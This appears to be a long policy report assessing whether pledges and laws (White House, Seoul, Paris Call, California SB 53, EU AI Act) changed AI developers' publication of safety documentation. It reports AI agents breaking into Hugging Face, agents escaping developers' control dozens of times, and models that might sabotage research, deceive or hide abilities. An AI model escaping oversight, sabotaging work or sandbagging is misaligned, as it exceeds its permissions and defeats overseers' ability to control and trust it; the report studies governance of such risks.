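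But private review hasn't replaced public reporting at OpenAI or Anthropic. In China, the standard filing tests don't measure a model's skill at hacking or biology, so having filed its test results can't explain why a company hasn't published results in those areas. Confidential reports also lack one of the main benefits of publication. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report, argues that companies have stronger reasons to follow good practice when they publish their safety measures and someone verifies them, because outsiders can then notice when a company falls short.

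### Reports at launch or on a schedule

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to treat launch day as the deadline for publishing a model card, as most complaints about missing cards do. The weeks before a launch are already hectic, and staff are under great pressure to finish anything that could block the release, even if they do it badly. A launch-day requirement could therefore produce rushed reports and distract safety researchers from more useful work. It could also delay useful models or encourage a company to keep its best ones to itself.

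Safety documentation published on launch day may also come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises safety policies that concentrate on the moment of release, an approach better suited to products such as cars, where the main danger is to the customer. AI companies use new models internally first. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside these companies were completing some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. A model could damage its developer's systems or sabotage its research before any customer had seen it.

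The main alternative is to report on a schedule. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, on the following terms:

- It covers every public model, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.
- It describes the situation no more than 30 days before publication.
- Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
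- It does the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar rule for internal models, with benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest, because Anthropic can now describe the risk instead of having to argue that it has met a particular standard. He also found that an earlier safeguards report had made colleagues more careful about weakening protections, since they would have to explain the change in the next update.

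Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give a more detached assessment from the research organisation GovAI. They welcome the coverage of internal models and the explanation of why Anthropic decided to proceed. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires a public outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model able to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, which may be private.

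Scheduled reports would be a poor replacement for launch-day cards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, so the first two were its newest public models for 12 and 10 weeks. If Anthropic had only published a report every three to six months, customers could have used either model until its successor came out without seeing its safety results. The rule on significantly more capable models might not have helped, because Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Anthropic also publishes system cards, so its customers don't face this problem, but customers of a company that copied only the schedule would.

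A reasonable compromise is to publish a short document at launch, with the main test results and the reasons for releasing the model, followed by a longer analysis on a schedule. The company needs those results to decide whether to release the model, so publishing them shouldn't cause much delay. Amazon has promised to publish "information about" its safety evaluations in connection with each frontier launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Amazon's plans to share results at only 25%, partly because that wording doesn't commit the company to publishing all of them.

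Testing earlier would also reduce the rush. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

### The burden on small developers

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that documentation requirements burden startups more than large companies. He writes for the investment firm a16z, which has a financial interest in keeping startups' costs down. A large company can divide the work among its lawyers and policy staff, while a startup may not even have a general counsel. Penalties for mistakes raise the cost because the company has to check everything, and different rules in each US state would multiply it. Perault fears that such rules would strengthen the largest companies. He also argues that forcing developers to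 speculate about future harms could violate the First Amendment, and cites two cases in which a federal appeals court blocked disclosure requirements in California laws.

The concern about fixed costs is reasonable, but it is a better argument for lighter rules for small companies than for letting large ones publish no documentation. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and allowing one analysis to cover a broad group of models. An exemption based only on company size would still be risky, since a small team could release a model with dangerous abilities. A rule based on what the model can do would avoid that risk, though someone would first have to test the model.

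Perault's own proposal is a brief fact sheet for each new base model, covering details such as the release date, supported languages, the company's headquarters and scores on standard benchmarks. The sheet would be easy to produce, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about severe risks. A company could complete it without disclosing that the model was excellent at designing weapons. His constitutional objection is also weaker for test results than for predictions, because a measured refusal rate is much closer to the factual information that he accepts companies could be required to publish.

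He would require less of startups that adapt someone else's model, because they can't know how the original developer trained it. His position is compatible with Chae and colleagues' call for updated cards if startups report only what they changed and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

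## Whether voluntary commitments changed what is published

Since 2023, governments have drawn up four main sets of voluntary commitments for AI developers to publish information about safety. The set from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 had a visible result, as nine companies published their first safety framework within ten months. There is little evidence that any of the four changed what companies publish with each new model. Part of the reason is that the wording mostly lets companies decide which models need a report and when it is due.

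### The terms of the four pledges

The Biden administration announced the first set of voluntary commitments in July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

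The White House commitment to publish reports on "significant" public releases "within scope" left companies considerable room. It didn't define "significant", and "public" excluded models that a company used internally or offered only to selected partners. "Within scope" originally meant models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose best model was slightly weaker than GPT-4 didn't have to publish a report. In September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The new wording covered every company's new flagship but still left out cheaper versions. Companies could also withhold dangerous-capability results if they thought publishing them would be irresponsible, and they had no deadline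 for publishing reports.

Applying this text to some of the disputed releases of 2025 shows how little it settles:

| Release | Did the White House text call for a report? |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably, since Google advertised it as better than its rivals, but a card 22 days late missed no deadline |
| GPT-4.1 | Probably not, if OpenAI was right that it wasn't a frontier model |
| o3-pro | Unclear, since it was stronger than o3 but used the same trained model |
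| Grok 4 | No, because xAI never signed |

The second set, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), started with 16 companies, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), and four more joined later. Signatories had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the AI summit in France in February 2025, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains. This is the only clear publication deadline in the four texts.

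The Seoul terms are much looser on everything else. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the main clause, in which companies promise "public transparency on the implementation" of their other commitments. They may withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges that balance for itself.

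The clause that British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking over Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't mention system cards or launch dates, so they had to infer a duty to publish test results promptly. Their reading is sensible because test results are the most obvious evidence that a company is assessing its models. But Google could reply that a framework and a late system card were enough.

The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process is harder to break than some national pledges because, as Wang and colleagues note, companies haven't signed it in the same way. The code has 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI, on subjects from data protection to transparency reporting. In the reporting process that goes with it, companies describe their own practices. These descriptions can be useful, but they don't replace test results on a particular model.

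The newest of the four is the Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Canadian page notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not Sakana AI's absence.

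*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the US and China didn't sign the call. Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese company.

The developers that did sign promised to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This text improves on the White House version because it covers developers of frontier models whether or not a release is "significant". But "known" is a poor choice of word, because a company that never tests whether its model could help with biological weapons has no such known risk to disclose.

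The signatories also agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to set up a public repository. If kept, this could be the most useful promise in the four texts, since readers can't currently compare different companies' safety results. However, "our" refers to policymakers, researchers and developers together, so no single company has to publish first. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement.

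| Pledge | Signatories | Models covered | What must be public | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Stronger than the industry's best, later than the company's own best | A report for each "significant" public release | No date |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Frontier models and systems | A safety framework, and "public transparency" on how the company carries out its commitments | February 2025 for the framework, no date for the rest |
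| G7 Hiroshima | No formal list of signatories | Advanced AI systems | Transparency reporting | – |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine or ten companies | Frontier models | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and "non-sensitive" findings | No date |

### The audit of 16 companies

Wang and colleagues checked how far all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator and initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, compared with 89.4% for the Transparency Index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

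The average score was 53.3% and the median was 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple, which had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13.3%. The paper gives two different totals for Palantir, but the discrepancy is in the security of model weights and doesn't affect the results on publication.

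For most of the commitments, a zero doesn't show that a company broke its word. A company that attacked its own model to find weaknesses and kept the results private would get no credit for it. Public reporting is the exception, because publishing is what the companies promised to do. They averaged 64% on it, better than on most of the other commitments, but that average combines easy items with hard ones:

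| What the company reported | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |

Companies earned about 85% of the available points on the four items about what a model can do, where it falls short and what people should use it for. They earned just over a third on the other three, which covered safety evaluations, risks to society and adversarial testing. Only Anthropic satisfied all seven. OpenAI had a high total but lost points for how it reported limitations and appropriate uses.

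The five companies that reported safety evaluations were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit in the Transparency Index for publishing risk results at release. The two studies looked at different models, but timing probably explains part of the gap. The White House text set no deadline, so the audit gave full credit for anything published by its cut-off date, however long after launch.

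The figure of five out of 16 (31%) is also somewhat unfair to the signatories. Several of them, such as Palantir and Salesforce, aren't known for building frontier models and may have had little or nothing that the original commitments covered. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving nearly identical commitments to companies with very different businesses. The pledge best fits the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Five of them reported safety evaluations, and Microsoft didn't.

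### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul deadline produced more measurable results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the March 2025 edition, a month after the deadline, the number had risen to twelve, with new frameworks from companies including Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

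About 60% of the 20 signatories had published a framework by roughly the time they had promised. The total was still twelve in December 2025. The burst of publication before the deadline, followed by nine months with no additions, suggests that the deadline mattered. Some of the nine companies might have written a framework anyway, but it would be a coincidence if they had all planned to do so in the same ten months.

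However, the frameworks scored poorly for quality. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the French nonprofit SaferAI, rated all twelve on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

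Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is judged by a standard borrowed from older ones. SaferAI also scored companies' written frameworks, not their behavior, which could be better than the frameworks require. Its criticism of the wording is harder to dismiss. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many left major steps such as pausing development optional, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". SaferAI concluded that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments, and found that some companies had weakened theirs in later versions without a clear justification.

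Nor did frameworks prevent the missing cards of 2025, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all had one when they released the models in question.

### The Chinese signatories

In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them. There seems to be no newer review of the Chinese signatories' compliance, but later events give a partial update.

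Z.ai, the only Chinese company among the original 16, has become somewhat more open, most recently by publishing two hacking scores for GLM-5.3. Those scores fall well short of a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute did not credit Z.ai with a new or updated framework in July 2026. Z.ai may have published one since, but on the available evidence it still hasn't kept its main promise from Seoul, almost two years after the deadline.

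DeepSeek has come closer to the Seoul standard than any other Chinese company, though it wasn't one of the original 16 signatories. It signed similar Chinese industry commitments in December 2024 but, according to AI Frontiers, was absent when companies renewed and slightly expanded them in July 2025. It published its risk policy in December 2026. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but has not come as close to meeting them, so signatures weren't a good guide to these two companies' behaviour.

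### Testing cause and effect

The companies that promised the most tend to publish the most. In the audit, the seven original White House signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the first group's two-month head start explains the difference. They think the commitments better fit how the first group already worked.

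The six highest-scoring companies in the audit were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Inflection, the only one of the seven original signatories outside the forum, is a much smaller company. It scored 36.7% and, despite signing early, did not come to document its models as Anthropic does.

Some safety documentation also predates the pledges. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made any commitment to the White House. Counting only the system cards published in 2024 would make it look as if the pledge had started a practice that already existed.

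A fair test would need a dated list of each company's releases, starting well before it signed, with a record of what it published at each launch. It would compare how much documentation rates changed among signatories and similar companies that hadn't signed, not just how high the rates were. Suppose signatories documented 50% of their releases before a pledge and 70% afterwards, while the other companies went from 10% to 30%. Signatories would still have a much higher rate, but both groups would have improved by 20 points, so the comparison would show no effect from the pledge.

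Researchers would struggle to find a group of similar developers that didn't sign. Almost every large American developer signed at least one of the White House and Seoul pledges, and most of the companies that signed neither are Chinese, with different customers, laws and release habits. xAI may be the most useful case, since it signed at Seoul but not at the White House. Its documentation has been better for some releases than others since Grok 4, but it had already signed by then, so signing doesn't explain those changes.

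It is too early to judge the Paris Call's effect. OpenAI published a full card with GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after signing, but it had done the same for most of its flagships for years. A card with dangerous-capability results for Mistral's next large model would be stronger evidence of an effect, because Mistral has published so little of this kind before.

### A standard without a penalty

The argument for the pledges is that they gave critics specific promises to cite. The Seoul commitments let the parliamentarians call Google's delay a broken promise rather than just regrettable, and Google didn't deny having made the promise. All 30 of the audit's indicators came from the White House text. SaferAI also says that laws in California and the EU now refer to safety frameworks, which most companies on METR's list first published after Seoul.

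The argument against voluntary commitments is that companies face few consequences for breaking them. When the White House announced its pledges, Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had reportedly not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The next month, the British government announced another set of voluntary commitments. Its technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether such promises were enough.

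Both readings fit the evidence, but for different kinds of promise. Companies mostly kept promises to publish one named document by a fixed date, which anyone could check. The promises about individual models were neither that specific nor that easy to check, so a company could leave out a report and plausibly deny breaking its word. Even the Seoul deadline worked only on companies that cared about their reputation with the governments involved. Mistral, Samsung, IBM and Z.ai weren't on METR's list in March 2025, and there is no sign that this had any consequences for them.

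The American government has started to use deadlines too. In September 2026, the Trump administration and major developers agreed on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies have until December 31 to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until January 31, 2027, to establish internal controls and independent compliance committees. The consequences of missing a deadline aren't known. None of these deadlines is for publishing anything, so a company could meet them all and still release its next model without a system card.

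## Whether US state law changed what is published

The voluntary pledges carried no penalty, but since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has let the state fine large AI developers that release a frontier model without a safety document. So far there is little sign that the law has made the big US developers publish more. Google and xAI had already improved their documentation in 2025, and OpenAI had long published system cards for its flagship models. The most questionable releases of 2026 either are not covered by the law or have led to no known penalty.

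### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

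| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty under the act | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation |

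The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. They are similar to Perault's proposed fact sheet and just as uninformative about severe risks. A developer with $400 million in revenue could publish them in half a page and wouldn't have to publish anything else. The act's penalty clause wouldn't apply even if the developer published nothing.

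A large frontier developer has to add four summaries to this transparency report:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to follow its framework

"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Anthropic's chapters on child safety, self-harm and political bias are voluntary because those topics fall outside this definition.

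SB 53 also lets a company choose its tests, because the report only has to summarise assessments made under its own framework. The law sets no minimum length for the report. A system card counts if it contains the required information, so Anthropic's 300-page card and a two-page summary could both comply.

The timing rule is much stricter than anything in the pledges. The report is due by the time the model is deployed, meaning made available to a third party to use, modify or copy. Under this rule, Google would have had trouble defending its 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. The rule also covers models offered only to selected partners, which the White House pledge left out.

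The report requirement has one exception, for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company might rely on it for an anonymous preview like Quasar Alpha, the disguised version of GPT-4.1, since such previews are partly meant to collect feedback. Without the exception, a company could not preview a frontier model anonymously, because the report has to include the developer's website.

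Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore usually be able to tell whether a company withheld a result or never had one, which they couldn't do for most of the documents missing in 2025.

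Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, so the publicity would probably hurt more.

### Flagships, stronger versions and foreign models

New flagship models from large US companies are the easiest case to judge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, is very likely above SB 53's computing threshold, and the card OpenAI published on launch day goes well beyond what the law requires.

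Grok 4.7 is a harder case, mainly because key facts are unclear. If xAI trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, a report was due by September 21, 2026, the day of release. A search found no model card. xAI could argue that its release page is the report, since SB 53 doesn't prescribe a format and the page includes two safety scores. But the page has no results on whether the model could escape human control and mentions no outside evaluators. Unless xAI published the rest elsewhere, the report looks incomplete. There is no public sign that California has pursued the matter.

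Outsiders can't be sure that a model is above the threshold if its developer keeps the training compute private. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether people outside a company can check who is covered.

SB 53's wording leaves open to dispute whether a stronger version of a documented model needs its own report. The act requires a new report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The threshold counts only training compute, and OpenAI's Pro versions share the standard versions' training, which suggests that they are neither new nor modified. But the act defines an AI model as a "system" that produces outputs from inputs, and a product that runs several attempts in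 parallel is arguably a different system. Brundage made much the same point about o3-pro before the law existed.

In practice, companies may end up deciding for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new report, because SB 53 requires each large developer to describe in its framework how it makes that decision. A company could write that extra computation never counts as such a change. The release of GPT-5.4 Pro without its own safety results, two months after the law took effect, might then be legal. Omissions of this kind were the most common among OpenAI's releases, and this is probably the largest gap in SB 53 that could allow them.

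Gemini 4 Carbon belongs in the same category only if it is a modified Argon. If Google trained it separately, it is a new frontier model, and Google had to publish a report by November 10 at the latest. Google could have added Carbon's results to the Argon report instead of publishing a separate card, but an unchanged Argon report would not be enough, because the summaries have to cover the model the company is deploying.

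A foreign open-weight model raises doubts at almost every step. Publishing weights clearly counts as deployment, since it lets third parties copy and modify the model, and the definition of a frontier developer has no exception for foreign companies. The computing threshold is the main obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. An invented model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need:

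6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the threshold. Later training would add to the total, but an efficient developer could build a model fairly close to the frontier without ever having to produce a report.

If the model is above the threshold, how much the developer has to disclose depends on its revenue. Alibaba is large enough that it would have to publish the full report, while a startup might have to publish only the basic facts. An American company that hosts or fine-tunes the model wouldn't take over the duty, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, that much computing power. If the foreign company has no office or assets in the United States, California would struggle to collect a fine.

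### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The accusation was not about a missing document, and OpenAI's system card for the model covers risks such as deleting users' data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

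The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that these safeguards were not enough because the framework also calls for protections against the model itself at this level, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so failing to do so would be a violation even if the system card was complete.

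OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It reads the framework as requiring the extra protections only when a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

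That reply has two weak points. First, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The second is the timing of the clarification. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

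SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could be liable for breaching the framework even if good faith protected it from a charge of misleading the public. A court might also ask whether the clarification was a material change to the framework, which a company has to publish, with a justification, within 30 days.

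The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

The case shows that precise promises now carry a legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because companies can choose their own plan and change it when they need to. A company that had written only that it "may consider" extra protections would have been almost impossible to accuse. SaferAI had found such phrases in many frameworks before the law took effect, and companies now have a reason to add more of them. A similar accusation against xAI in 2025 carried no such legal risk. Shortly after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that xAI had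 released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of a safety policy it had published that August.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of endangering the public and misleading people about its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

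Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, gives the suit's two legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws and not SB 53, so the suit should not be counted as the first SB 53 case. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that other laws forbid, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

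The dispute also shows how little SB 53 requires companies to tell the public about models they haven't released. OpenAI didn't have to publish a transparency report on the experimental agents because it hadn't deployed them. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those reports are confidential too. Most kinds of incident listed in the law involve death or injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.

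Investigators have also had trouble getting information. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company allegedly responded to subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

OpenAI has asked California for a stricter law. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls. This would address the Hugging Face attack fairly directly. A critic told Fortune (2026) that the cost of such monitoring could protect established companies from smaller competitors. Monitoring might produce more incident reports,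 but it wouldn't close the documentation gap for Pro versions.

### Before and after January 2026

If SB 53 had changed what companies publish, documentation should have improved around the time it took effect, or perhaps after Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

| Developer | Before the signing, 2025 | October–December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4 card at least six weeks late, then a card for Grok 4 Fast | Card for Grok 4.1 | Cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.6, none found for Grok 4.7 |
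| Google | First Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days late | Gemini 3 Pro card on launch day, plus a severe-risk report | Thin card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, long report for Gemini 4 Argon, no separate card found for Carbon |
| OpenAI | No card for GPT-4.1, full card for GPT-5 | Short update card for GPT-5.2 | Full card for GPT-6.2, documents for several updates, some separate results for GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Meta | Little risk information with Llama 4 | – | Card for Muse Spark 1.3, more evaluations than before |

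xAI's improvement began too early for the law to have required it. Its cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast both carry dates before the signing. The company may have been preparing for a law that it expected to pass. Companies were certainly following the bill, since OpenAI (2025) wrote to the state about it that August. But fear of criticism after Grok 4 explains the timing just as well, and the one card that seems to be missing since then is from nine months after SB 53 took effect.

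Google's best improvement, the Gemini 3 Pro documents, came in November 2025, after the law was signed but before its deadline. By then Google had faced months of complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the law is at most one of several likely causes. Google's record in 2026 is mixed, with a detailed Argon report and a thin Gemini 3.5 Flash card.

Documentation for OpenAI's flagships changed least, because they already had full cards, but in 2026 the company covered more variants and updates. SB 53 might have encouraged this, since documenting every variant avoids arguments about which ones are "substantially modified". However, OpenAI had tested GPT-5 Pro separately for biology in August 2025 and was already publishing updates to older cards, so this too looks like an expansion of existing practice.

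Meta's record fits a legal effect best, because the company started from so little and has since run more evaluations. However, its latest card covers a different family of models, and the card's publication date is unclear. A new team or product strategy could also have produced the same change without California's law.

The legislature should have expected an effect about this small. In the act's findings, it acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and said that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. SB 53 mostly made the better companies' existing practice the minimum. Its value may therefore be in stopping companies from publishing less when competition increases, which a comparison of two years can't detect. The requirement that companies justify changes to their frameworks should be easier to check, because SaferAI had found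 companies weakening theirs without a clear explanation.

### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act is the law most similar to California's SB 53. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the two as similar in October 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the New York bill. She signed it that December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature that brought it closer to SB 53. The act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it can't have required anything that companies published in 2026. A company that already writes a full report for California will probably need to add little for New York.

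Congress could override both laws. SB 53 says that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and lawmakers have tried several times to pass a federal law that would do so. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the draft and a safety group's objection that it did too little about advanced AI.

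A Senate draft in September would override state AI laws, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress hadn't passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, according to Barmann. SB 53 therefore remains in force.

To guarantee that system cards stay public, any such bill would need its own duty to publish. A duty of care might make companies test more thoroughly, and a power to block models would give officials a reason to demand the results, but neither would by itself require companies to make those results public. If Congress overrode SB 53 for three years without adding a publication requirement of its own, a US developer could again release a flagship model without a report and break no state law.

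In a letter of August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature adopted a limited version, which lets companies follow an approved federal standard for reporting incidents but not for transparency reports. That distinction was sensible, because a safety agreement with a federal agency can be confidential, and a company could have satisfied it without telling its customers anything.

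Disclosure laws also face challenges in court. xAI sued in December 2025 to block a separate California law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows companies to redact trade secrets. Even if a court or Congress removed California's requirements, developers that offer their models in Europe would still have duties under EU law.

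## Whether EU law changed what is published

The EU's AI Act entitles officials to far more information about AI models than California's SB 53 does, but most of it can stay confidential, so a developer can comply without publishing a safety report. Officials have only been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, and there is little evidence so far that the act has changed which safety documents companies publish with new models.

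### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their developers have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
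- publish a summary of the data used in training

The last is the only one that involves publishing a document, and it has nothing to do with safety tests.

If a model has "systemic risk", which roughly means it could cause large-scale harm because of its capabilities, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

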